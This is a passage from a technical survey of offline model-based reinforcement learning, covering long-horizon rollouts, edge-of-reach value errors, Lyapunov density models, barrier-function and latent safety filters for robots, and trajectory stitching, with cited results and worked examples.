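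The function for $h$ steps needs more data than a one-step model. It needs examples of a state followed by $h$ actions, which amounts to window support, while a one-step model needs examples of each state-action pair. The network can generalise across action sequences, but it lacks the built-in assumption that lets a one-step model combine separate steps.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that predicts the result of ten actions at a time, so a 100-step rollout takes ten predictions instead of 100. In a simulated puzzle, the error of a one-step model diverged over 100 steps, while models that predicted 5, 10 or 25 actions ahead accumulated much less error. The policy draws several ten-action chunks from a model of the recorded behaviour and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This keeps each chunk close to recorded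 sequences, but two successive chunks may never have followed each other in the data.

With up to 100 million recorded transitions, the method solved 99% of the hardest puzzles and 30% of tasks that involved moving eight cubes. The other methods that planned or learned with a model solved at most 1% of either. Chunks that were too long made performance worse, because predicting many steps without intermediate feedback is difficult. The method failed completely in the largest maze for a simulated humanoid robot, where a method without a model succeeded 82% of the time. Park and colleagues blame this failure on the abrupt changes when feet touch the ground, which are hard to predict in chunks of any length.

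Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that diffusion models, which generate all the steps of a segment together, do not require training a separate function for every horizon.

### Failures with a perfect model

If model error were the only problem with long plans, a perfect model would solve it. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. Uncertainty penalties then vanish, so all methods that rely on them become identical. In the table, 100 is roughly an expert's score. MOBILE was the strongest of the penalised methods, and RAVL is the alternative the paper proposes.

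| Task (medium-expert data) | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause lies in how these methods deal with long horizons. To limit compounding errors, they use rollouts of only $k$ steps, each starting from a recorded state, and rely on a learned value function $Q$ for everything after that. They train $Q$ with the update

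$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

which adjusts the value at $s$ using the value at the next state $s'$. Some states can be reached in $k$ steps from the data but not in fewer. They appear only at the very end of rollouts, as $s'$ and never as $s$. The method uses their values but never corrects them. If one of these values is too high by chance, the policy learns to head for that state, and the error spreads to all the states before it.

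Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a simple two-dimensional world with known dynamics and ten-step rollouts. The estimated values grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary state at the edge of the rollouts' reach, regardless of the rewards. Correcting the values only at the edge states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely. RAVL has a similar effect without knowing the correct values. It trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate, which makes its values cautious where the functions disagree.

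Every transition in these rollouts was correct, so no test of the model could have caught the failure. The plan looked good because the value function predicted high returns after the last step. A planner that sums rewards over a fixed number of steps and assigns no value to the final state avoids this problem, but it ignores everything that happens later, including whether any familiar transitions lead out of that state.

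The result also suggests a different explanation for the success of MOPO and similar methods. Their penalties are highest far from the data, where edge states are common, so they may have worked mainly by discouraging the policy from entering those regions. Sims and colleagues think this is the main explanation on the standard benchmark, where the learned models are very accurate, but they expect both problems to occur together elsewhere.

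### Hundreds of steps

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, draw the practical conclusion that rollouts should be much longer. Over $H$ steps, the estimated value of an action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H Q(\hat s_H,\pi(\hat s_H)).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the value function $Q$ at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but less than 0.01 after 500. Longer rollouts therefore rely less on $Q$ and more on the model's predicted rewards.

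The NEUBAY method trains 100 models and uses one for each rollout. It applies no uncertainty penalty, but it stops the rollout when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Rollouts commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps. The network design also limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the total movement grows at most linearly, though the predictions can still be wrong. Without this limit, the predicted states in one task began to diverge after about ten steps.

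The stopping rule is a per-step support check on predicted states, and making it stricter lowered scores. On 12 locomotion datasets, the average score was 80.1 with the threshold set at the highest disagreement in the data. It fell to 45.1 when the threshold excluded the top 1% of recorded pairs, and to 22.5 when it excluded the top 10%. The stricter rules ended rollouts sooner, and the value estimates became far too high. An uncertainty penalty can counter this, and in one task where NEUBAY did badly, adding the penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

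NEUBAY's average was close to the best competing method's 83.6. It did well on low-quality data and on data with moderately broad coverage. It was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. In mazes for a four-legged robot, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method. Ni and colleagues chose two settings per dataset by testing in the true environment, which is common in this field, but a user with only a fixed log couldn't do that.

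*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) measures how long predictions stay accurate by comparing two models of a four-legged robot on a recorded segment that neither had trained on. Both predicted the joint angles to within 0.03 radians for the first 32 steps, the length used in training. After that, the model trained with a fixed truncation diverged, and its predicted pose had collapsed by step 96. The model trained with truncation based on uncertainty was still within about 0.08 radians (4.6 degrees) after 160 steps.

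*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models that predict images of a robot arm at work. One existing type of model began to deviate substantially at step 50 in several trajectories, and by step 100 its predictions were badly corrupted in all three long tasks shown. A model trained differently stayed much closer to the real images. Both comparisons replay action sequences from recorded trajectories, so they don't measure how quickly the error grows when a planner combines familiar steps in a new order or picks the plan that benefits most from the model's errors.

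## Steps that are familiar now but lead out of the data

A per-step support check can fail even if the learned model is perfect. Suppose a driving school's recordings contain hundreds of fast approaches to a sharp bend, and each recording stops when the instructor takes over. Driving fast toward the bend is then a familiar step, but the data contain no examples of what to do next. A planner that only checks the current step will approve it and reach the bend with only unfamiliar actions to choose from.

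Suppose a state S has two actions. Action 1 has density 0.3 and leads to a state X, where the only action has density 0.01 and leads back to X. Action 2 has density 0.1 and leads back to S, so the agent can repeat it forever. Both actions at S pass a per-step test with a threshold of 0.05, but action 1 takes the agent to X, where the only action fails the test.

### Lyapunov density models

Kang and colleagues score each state-action pair by the lowest density that the agent will have to accept from then on, provided it chooses its later actions as well as possible. For a deterministic process $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$, the score is

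$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge0}\;\big[-\ln P(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $P$ is the density of the data. The negative logarithm turns a low density into a high score, and a threshold of 0.05 becomes an upper limit of 3.00.

| Pair | Density | Negative log density | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, action 1 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 4.61 |
| S, action 2 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| X, only action | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

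Both actions at S have a negative log density below 3.00, but only action 2 has a $G$ below it.

This $G$ is an example of a Lyapunov density model. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, with which engineers prove that a system can stay near a resting point. Such a function gives every state an energy, and a suitable action can always keep the energy from rising. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function of states and actions that meets two conditions:

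1. After any pair $(s,a)$, there is a next action $a'$ with $G(f(s,a),a')\le G(s,a)$.
2. Every pair satisfies $G(s,a)\ge-\ln P(s,a)$.

Kang and colleagues prove that the pairs with $G\le-\ln c$ then form a control-invariant set, so an agent that starts inside the set can stay inside it for ever. The first condition ensures that there is always a next action that keeps $G$ at or below this limit, and the second ensures that every pair in the set has a density of at least $c$. Other functions can meet the two conditions, but the formula above gives the largest invariant sets and so restricts the planner least.

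To compute $G$, we start with $G_0=-\ln P$ and repeat the backup

$$G_{k+1}(s,a)=\max\Big\{-\ln P(s,a),\;\min_{a'}G_k(f(s,a),a')\Big\}.$$

In the small example, the first round raises only the score of action 1, from 1.20 to 4.61, and further rounds change nothing. For larger problems, Kang and colleagues use only recorded transitions to train a neural network that approximates the backup.

The invariant set can be much smaller than the region the data cover. In one example, a system spirals away from its centre unless something corrects it. When the recorded actions were random and mostly small, the data contained few of the corrections needed to keep the system in place, and the invariant set at a high density level shrank to a small area around the centre. When the data came from a noisy controller that kept the system stable, most of the dense region was invariant. The data therefore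 need to include the actions that keep the system in well-covered states, as well as the states themselves.

### Running out of data just past the horizon

A planner that looked two steps ahead would have rejected action 1. But for any fixed planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case in which a density test fails, even if the planner has the exact dynamics and data distribution.

In an example with a horizon of ten steps, an agent starts at position 0 on a number line. Each action is the number of places it moves to the right, negative for moves to the left, and the reward equals that number. The data contain single steps right from positions 0 to 9, single steps left from positions 0 to −9, and standing still at −10. Each of these 21 position-action pairs has probability 1/22. The remaining 1/22 is spread evenly over 100 different actions at position 10, so each has a probability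 of only 1/2,200.

A planner requires each of the next ten actions to have a probability of at least 1/22. Ten steps to the right meet this requirement and earn the most, so the planner takes the first step and plans again. But at position 1 the data contain only steps to the right, so even turning back is unfamiliar. If the agent keeps to recorded actions, it ends up at position 10, where every recorded action is rare.

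The Lyapunov density model scores the first step right at 7.70 and the first step left at 3.09, which is exactly the limit, so it allows only the step left. The agent can then walk to −10 and stay there. An 11-step horizon would also solve this case, but it would fail if the line were one place longer. Longer horizons also take more computation and let a learned model's errors build up over more steps.

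### When the scores are only approximate

The theorem assumes that $G$ is exact. A learned $G$ has errors from the density model and from fitting the backup, and most of the error analysis also needs a discount factor $\gamma<1$ in the backup, which gives later steps less weight. If X came five steps after action 1 instead of one, then with $\gamma=0.9$ it would add only 2.72 to the score, and action 1 could stay within the limit of 3.00.

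Kang and colleagues bound the average error of the learned scores, after many rounds of the backup, by

$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average fitting error in any round. They define $\rho$ as the largest factor by which the density can rise along a trajectory. However, the proof needs a limit on how far the density can fall. In the small example, a fitting error at X, which makes up 1% of the data, carries over to action 1, which makes up 30%.

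A second bound concerns the density that the agent can maintain. If the density model itself is exact and the first action's learned score is within the limit, there are later actions with

$$\ln P(s_t,a_t)\;\ge\;\gamma^{-t}\left(\ln c-\frac{\rho\,\epsilon}{c\,(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

With $c=0.05$, $\gamma=0.99$ and no fitting error, the guaranteed density falls to about 0.0003 after 100 steps. With $\rho=10$ and a fitting error of 0.001, it is below one in ten billion at the next step. The paper also gives an undiscounted version for processes that settle down after a limited number of steps. This version doesn't weaken over time, but it still divides the error by $c$. These bounds are more useful for seeing which errors matter than for certifying a real system. The corresponding bound for a density test over $H$ steps gives no guarantee after step $H$.

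### Hopping, landing and insulin

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: hopping a one-legged robot to a target position, landing a spacecraft on a pad, and keeping a patient's blood glucose near a set level by giving insulin. They compared four planners. Three of them sampled 1,024 actions (8,000 for the spacecraft), predicted the result of each with a learned model, and took the best one that passed a constraint. One planner used a Lyapunov density model as its constraint, another used a density threshold, and the third used a limit on the disagreement among five models. The fourth planner had no constraint.

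The Lyapunov density model earned the highest median reward in all three tasks when each method used its best threshold. The planner without a constraint rarely succeeded. The threshold mattered a great deal. The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold, reached its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one.

The planner looked only one action ahead, so these experiments compare the method with the most short-sighted form of density test. Before training the Lyapunov density model for the hopping and landing tasks, the researchers also assigned low densities by hand to states where a run had ended early, such as when the robot fell. The plain density test used the density model's own output, so some of the method's advantage may come from the hand-assigned densities. They didn't do this in the glucose task, where the method still did better.

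### What the guarantee leaves out

In the small example, the model would accept action 2 a thousand times in a row even if no recording contained it twice. $G$ is the largest negative log density along the future, so it stays the same however often the agent repeats a familiar step. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone has combined the steps in that order before. The negative log probability of a whole trajectory, by contrast, sums one term for each uncertain event, so it generally grows as the plan gets longer.

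If the state is Markov, checking that each step and the ones after it are familiar is usually what we want, because a model that predicts one step at a time only needs familiar inputs. But if the state leaves something out, looking further ahead doesn't help, because the later steps look familiar too. In the haulage log, a tall lorry's route from A through J to D would pass the check as long as parking at D is common. A dose every day for the patient without symptoms would also pass.

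The glucose experiment has a similar gap, because its state includes the current glucose level and food intake but not the insulin still active from earlier doses. Kang and colleagues extend their analysis to incomplete observations by replacing the next state with the average next observation, but the same kind of average hid the low bridge.

### Barriers around the data

A control barrier function does a similar job for a continuously moving system. It is a function $B$ of the state that is positive or zero inside an allowed set and negative outside. At every moment, the chosen action must satisfy

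$$\frac{dB}{dt}+\kappa(B)\ge0,$$

where $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. The closer $B$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so the system can't cross the boundary. Younger's condition on the safety margin is a version of this for separate time steps. A filter can take any controller's proposed action and replace it with the closest one that satisfies the condition.

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (*In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, 2023) learned such a function from camera images, with familiar states as the allowed set. They had only safe recordings, so they had to create examples of unfamiliar states. They trained a network to estimate how likely each action was in the recordings, sampled unlikely actions, and predicted where each would lead one step later. They then trained $B$ to be positive at recorded states, negative at these predicted ones, and consistent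 with the condition above for recorded actions. These negative examples are imperfect because an unlikely action can lead to a familiar state.

They tested the filter on a robot crossing a room with an obstacle and on a car driving around a corridor. The proposed actions ignored obstacles and walls. In the table, leaving the room also counts as a collision in the first task, and intervention is the total squared change the filter made to the proposed actions.

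| Filter | Room: time in collision | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Model disagreement, best threshold | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |
| Action density, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |

The barrier function prevented more collisions than the strictest density test while changing the proposed actions much less. A density test must be strict everywhere to block the few common actions that lead to danger, whereas the barrier function can change actions only where danger is near.

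In the room task, each recording lasted two seconds and each test run lasted five, so no recording could cover a whole test run. The robot didn't need a recording that long, because its position and velocity command determine where it goes next. Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee invariance, because training encourages the conditions only at a finite set of points.

### Counting unfamiliarity as a failure

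A latent safety filter works with latent states, which are compressed descriptions that a network computes from camera images and other sensor readings. It learns a value $V$ that tells us whether the robot can still avoid failure. Leaving out the discount, this value satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$, and $\ell(z)$ is negative if $z$ is a failure. With the signs reversed, this has the same form as the backup for Lyapunov density models. At each step, the filter checks $V$ at the predicted next state and switches to a fallback action if the value is too low.

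Seo and colleagues add unfamiliarity to the definition of failure. They replace $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\;k\,(\epsilon_u-u)\},$$

where $u$ measures how much an ensemble of models disagrees about the transition into $z$, $k$ is a positive constant, and $\epsilon_u$ is a threshold that they calibrate on held-out data. A transition with $u$ above the threshold now counts as a failure in the same way as a crash. The filter therefore avoids states from which the robot would later be forced into either.

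The first test used a simulated car and 1,000 recordings in which it never entered a forbidden area. The filter's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, was 94%. Accuracy was 92% when the filter used the density of state-action pairs instead of ensemble disagreement, and 77% when it used the density of states alone. The states-only version recognised only 56% of the unsafe states.

In a harder task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Without a filter, 41% of 1,000 runs failed. A filter that accounted only for the recorded kinds of failure reduced this to 30%, and one that also accounted for unfamiliarity reduced it to 20%. The share of runs that neither succeeded nor failed rose from 1% to 8%, because the filter sometimes kept the robot from finishing.

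### Familiar but wrong, unfamiliar but harmless

Cao and Bansal found that a filter based on ensemble disagreement can flag too few states or too many. In their slippery zone, where the car moves faster than the model expects, the ensemble's predictions were wrong but agreed so closely that the disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. In a simulated task with a robot arm, the same kind of filter had the lowest failure rate when the researchers disturbed the model's timing or delayed its observations, but it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

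Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and assumes the worst of them. It doesn't avoid states just because they are unfamiliar. In tests where a real robot arm threw a tomato into a bin, with delayed camera images, the filter rescued twice as many of the runs that would otherwise have failed as the best competing filter did. However, it can adapt to an error only after detecting it, and Cao and Bansal offer no formal guarantee of safety.

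*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) applies a familiarity test to the dangers a filter guards against. The filter assumes the worst plausible outcome of each action. For example, an egg sliding off a spatula might flip over, depending on how much oil is underneath. Searching a learned model for bad outcomes can also turn up physically impossible ones, which would make the filter reject safe actions, so the method excludes outcomes unlike the data. On a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. The method can handle hidden factors whose effects appear in the data, but not one like the low bridge, which left no trace in the log.

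The filters also have support problems. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a filter's value function learns mostly from the behaviour of a cautious fallback policy. It is then used to evaluate a different policy, which visits other states and tries other actions, so its estimates can be poor where accuracy matters most.

The filter can also fail to distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe transitions must refuse at least this share of the safe ones. In a navigation task, the filter with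 the lowest overlap used a separate network trained only on safety labels. It refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. However, the overlap can only reveal conflicts that are in the data.

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) is the most direct successor to the Lyapunov density model. It starts with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict actions from recorded trajectories. Before acting, the system generates several possible trajectories, keeps the segments that satisfy a Lyapunov condition, and feeds them back to the network as examples to follow. In simulated tests, this reduced failures and penalties for unsafe behavior by up to half without retraining the network.

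Han and colleagues use occupancy estimated from the model's own rollouts instead of the density of the data, so a state that the model often predicts by mistake could look well supported. Their method selects whole segments but scores each state-action pair separately, so a segment can meet the method's condition even if its steps never occurred together in the data.

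## Stitching recorded trajectories in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning sometimes solves tasks that no recorded trajectory completes. It can do this by stitching, or joining parts of different recorded trajectories into a sequence that does not appear in the data. The route A–J–D in the haulage log is stitched from the first leg of one recorded trip and the second leg of another. It has per-step support but no whole-trajectory support, so experiments on stitching are the most direct evidence on whether such plans work.

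### Carrying value through a shared state

Suppose the log also records what the firm earned on each leg, and some lorries drive from A to another depot, E.

| Recorded trip | Earnings per leg | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A–J–B | 4, then 1 | 5 |
| A–E | 5 | 5 |
| C–J–D | 0, then 6 | 6 |

The best route from A is A–J–D, which would earn 10. A value-based method finds it with the Bellman backup, which sets the value of an action to its reward plus the value of the best action at the next state:

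$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

At J, the road to D is worth 6 and the road to B is worth 1. The road from A to J is therefore worth 4 + 6 = 10, compared with 5 for the road to E. The 6 comes from lorries that started at C, but the backup uses only the value at J, regardless of how a lorry got there. This makes stitching possible, but it would also send a tall lorry from A under the low bridge.

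Return-conditioned imitation instead trains a network to predict which action the recorded lorries took in each state, given how much they went on to earn from there. To use it, we ask for a total, and after each leg the program subtracts what the lorry has just earned. Suppose we ask for 5 at A, the most that any recorded trip from A earned. The network picks J or E with equal probability. If it picks J, the lorry earns 4 and the requested total falls to 1. The recorded lorries that earned 1 from J went to B, so the network picks B. The total is 5 whether it first picks J or E.

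We could ask for 10, but the network has never received that input at A. Both roads out of A led to a total of 5, so the data give no reason to prefer J. If the network responds by mixing the recorded choices, it drives to E half of the time. In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use this assumption about unfamiliar inputs to prove that Decision Transformer, the best-known method of this type, can fail to stitch even when the data contain every state-action pair. They also prove, without this assumption, that any method that uses only the current state and the requested total will fall short of the best total on some problem with full state-action coverage, by at least half the maximum reward for one step. This is because a collection of states, actions and remaining totals doesn't determine the rewards of single steps, so two problems with different best plans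 can produce identical training data.

Decision Transformer's developers reported in 2021 that it could stitch, but later tests contradicted this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes stitching as the method's central limitation and notes that value-based methods can outperform it on tasks that require stitching.

Newer versions of return-conditioned imitation can stitch to some extent. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that conditions on the highest total that any recorded trajectory earned from the current state. In the haulage example it conditions on 5 at A and 6 at J, so every lorry that reaches J goes on to D. It still can't choose between J and E at A, and earns 7.5 on average. An extended version that looks further ahead can find the best policy within the data. Zhou and colleagues'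 own remedy is to learn models of the transitions and the logging policy, use them to generate new trajectories, and imitate the best. This would produce A–J–D for the same reason that the step-by-step estimate gave that route a positive probability.

Imitation also has an advantage over value-based methods, which need Bellman completeness and so can require a very large network. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which a value network needs a number of hidden units that grows in proportion to the number of states, while return-conditioned imitation needs only a fixed number. However, this only helps if the recorded data include a trajectory worth imitating.

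### Trajectories that never quite meet

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact stitching from generalized stitching. In exact stitching, the data contain a trajectory from the start to some waypoint and another from that waypoint to the goal, but none from the start to the goal. In generalized stitching, the trajectories that leave the start share no waypoint with those that arrive at the goal, so the learner must also bridge the gap between them.

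Recorded trajectories rarely cross at exactly the same state when states have many dimensions. As Bortkiewicz and colleagues put it, an ant crawling on a sheet of paper crosses its own path far more often than a fly in an empty room. Suppose we round every coordinate of a state to one of ten values and the recorded states are spread evenly. A million states form about 500 billion pairs. With two coordinates, about five billion of these pairs match. With 20 coordinates, the expected number of matching pairs is about five billionths. Real states cluster, so matches are more common, but a robot's joint angles and velocities still hardly ever repeat exactly.

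When recorded trajectories pass near each other but share no states, stitching depends on generalisation. The value network has to assign similar values to similar states, so that a high value on one trajectory raises the values on another nearby. This works only if similar states have similar futures. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall have almost the same coordinates, but a robot may need a hundred steps to get from one to the other.

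Generalisation might also let Monte Carlo methods stitch, though traditionally only temporal-difference methods are thought to do so. Temporal-difference methods learn values using the Bellman backup or a close relative of it. Monte Carlo methods learn values from the total that followed in the same recording, so they would value the road from A to J at 5. However, a network that represents similar situations in similar ways might combine experiences even if its training never does so explicitly.

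### Start and goal never seen together

A similar problem arises when the task is to reach a goal instead of earning a reward. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes stitching as generalisation to new pairs of state and goal. An imitation learner takes its training goals from later in the same recording. In the haulage log, it trains on A with the goal B and C with the goal D, but never on A with the goal D. More recordings don't help, because the logging policy never produces that pair.

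D4RL, a popular collection of benchmark datasets from 2020, had hidden this weakness. Its designers included mazes as tests of stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occurred together in training. They therefore recorded new data in the same six mazes, three for a rolling ball and three for a four-legged robot. Each logging policy stayed in its own region, with only a small overlap between regions, and the tests required routes from one region to another.

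Decision Transformer and a simpler imitation method called RvS both performed poorly. In the ball mazes, ten times as much data barely improved Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect. The few successes were partly luck. In a five-state example, three of ten trained networks reached the goal because they had learned to take the same action in the starting state whatever the goal was, and that action happened to be correct. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct action depended on the goal, all ten failed.

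Their remedy is to alter the training goals. Before training, they group similar states into clusters. For half of the training examples, they pick another recorded state from the original goal's cluster and use a later state from that state's trajectory as the new goal. An example that says "at A, with goal J, drive to J" can become "at A, with goal D, drive to J". This improved RvS on five of the six mazes and on all four tasks with images. The supporting theorem assumes that nearby states are about equally easy to reach, which can be false if there are walls or if the state leaves something out. If it leaves out vehicle height, for instance, the altered example about D would be wrong for a tall lorry.

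OGBench (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) contains tasks designed to require stitching. Its developers point out that stitching is useful even when every recording is flawless. A robot that has only seen single objects moved can combine two such recordings to move two objects in one run. In the "stitch" versions of its mazes, each recording covers at most four blocks, while the start and goal in the largest maze can be up to 30 blocks apart, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025). A solution covering that distance needs at least eight recorded pieces.

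Lee and Choi (2025) compare several methods on these datasets in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*. The table gives the methods' success rates for the four-legged robot.

| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL (temporal-difference) | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| CRL (Monte Carlo) | 53% | 11% | 0% |
| HIQL (temporal-difference, with subgoals) | 94% | 67% | 2% |
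| Diffusion planner, original data | 71% | 36% | 0% |
| Same planner, stitched data | 97% | 93% | 87% |

The type of learning does not explain these results well. CRL did better than GCIQL here, but CRL scored 0% in all the corresponding mazes for a rolling point, while GCIQL reached 21% and 31% in the two smaller ones. Distance mattered more, since the methods in the table that used only the original data nearly or completely failed in the giant maze, even though its recordings contain the same kinds of short movement. Supported steps therefore don't guarantee that a learner will combine them. Lee and Choi also tested two diffusion planners built to compose short segments, which reached 20% and 65% in the giant maze without stitched data.

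### Four boxes and an unseen arrangement

Stitching failures are easier to diagnose in the simpler world that Bortkiewicz and colleagues built, where an agent moves boxes around a small grid by picking them up and putting them down. The agents gather their own experience instead of learning from a fixed log, but the researchers still know exactly which states occur in training.

In one task, the agent practises moving all the boxes from one quarter of a 6-by-6 grid to an adjacent quarter, and is then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. It could do this by exact stitching, which here means moving every box to an adjacent quarter, as it had practised, and then doing the same again to reach the opposite one. With one box, a temporal-difference method called DQN succeeded almost every time, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test than in training. DQN's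 success rate declined as the number of boxes grew, reaching 0% with four boxes.

In the recorded runs, the agent often carried one box onward before the others had reached the intermediate quarter. This left the boxes in an arrangement that had never occurred in training, which may explain why the agent failed. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call such a case open because typical solutions are likely to pass through unseen states. In a closed case, every solution can stay among states from the training data.

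The agent failed after leaving familiar states, although a solution made entirely of familiar states existed. A check on state support would have detected the unfamiliar arrangements without checking whether the full sequence had occurred before. The failure is sometimes easy to misread as evidence for whole-trajectory support because the planned sequence of two moves was new, even though each half was familiar.

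Results were much better in closed cases. In a second task on a 5-by-5 grid, the agent practised with one of three boxes already in place, and in the test it had to move all three. Every arrangement was familiar, but the combination of start and goal was new, and no waypoint connected the two in the training data. The temporal-difference methods did almost as well in the test as in training. The Monte Carlo methods also stitched, except for a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which the authors think explored too little.

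Network size mattered more than the choice between the two types of learning. The researchers replaced the critic, the network that estimates values, with a deeper one whose layers were four times as wide. This narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both types. A bigger Decision Transformer, however, stitches no better. The results may differ because Decision Transformer imitates recorded actions, while the critic learns to judge which goals an action leads to. The agents trained with the critic also explored far more of their small world. The study covered only grids with six actions, so the effect may differ for robots.

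### Familiar actions or only familiar states

A planner can stitch more freely if it accepts new actions between familiar states. The usual restriction in offline reinforcement learning is an action-support constraint, which limits the Bellman backup to actions that someone took in the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal D}Q(s',a').$$

This is per-step support built into the learning rule. It permits any new sequence of familiar state-action pairs, including A–J–D. Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, relax it to a state-only constraint. Their method values moves from one state to another, and the backup may consider any recorded state that the agent can reach in one step:

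$$Q(s,s')\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{\substack{s''\in\mathcal D\\ s''\text{ reachable from }s'}}Q(s',s'').$$

In a 10-by-10 maze with four recorded trajectories covering 57 cells, an agent under the action-support constraint finds the goal from only 11 of those cells. Under the state-only constraint, it finds the goal from all 57, because it can step between neighbouring cells on different trajectories even if that step was never recorded. For deterministic processes, the state-only policy is provably never worse. To guarantee the best policy in the worst case, an action-support method needs data on every action in every state, whereas the state-only method needs each state only once.

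The proof assumes that the method knows which states are reachable. In the maze, any recorded neighbouring cell is. For robots, Hepburn and colleagues have to estimate it with two learned networks. An inverse model $I$ proposes an action that should lead from $s$ to $s'$, and a forward model $f$ predicts where that action leads. The method accepts the move if

$$\|f(s,I(s,s'))-s'\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

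Both networks learn from the same recordings, which may not include the proposed action in that state. The test can therefore pass because both networks make the same mistake. An action-support constraint would exclude such an action from the start.

On nine D4RL datasets for simulated walking and hopping robots, the method averaged 90, compared with 67 for BCQ, the original action-support method, and 77 for the more recent IQL. In six D4RL mazes, it averaged 52, compared with 19 for BCQ and 63 for IQL. The state-only constraint doesn't always score higher, partly because the reachability estimates contain errors. It also allows a wider choice of actions, which is a disadvantage if the support check is meant to keep a plan close to what people have done before.

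### Writing stitched trajectories into the data

Some methods create stitched trajectories first and then train an ordinary learner on them. This lets a program accept or reject each join before training. A join is valid only if its target state is within reach, its actions lead there, and the recorded continuation still works from the state where the agent arrives.

One way to choose a reachable target is to compare it with the state that actually followed. Hepburn and Montana (2022) do this in *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they look for recorded states that could replace the next state in a trajectory. An ensemble of models estimates how likely each next state is. The method accepts a candidate only if its lowest likelihood estimate exceeds the highest estimate for the actual next state, and if its estimated value is also higher. Another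 network then generates the connecting action. Behaviour cloning on the stitched data improved most where the recordings were uneven. The average score rose from 34.3 to 50.5 with data saved while another program was still learning, but only from 104.3 to 104.6 with expert data.

When trajectories are further apart, a single action can't connect them. DiffStitch (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) joins a low-reward trajectory to a high-reward one with several generated states. It uses a diffusion model, which creates sequences by gradually removing noise, to generate a continuation of the first trajectory. From this it estimates how many steps the join needs, then fills in the missing states. An inverse model supplies the actions. A separate model then predicts the result of each action, and the method discards the join if any prediction is too far from the corresponding generated state.

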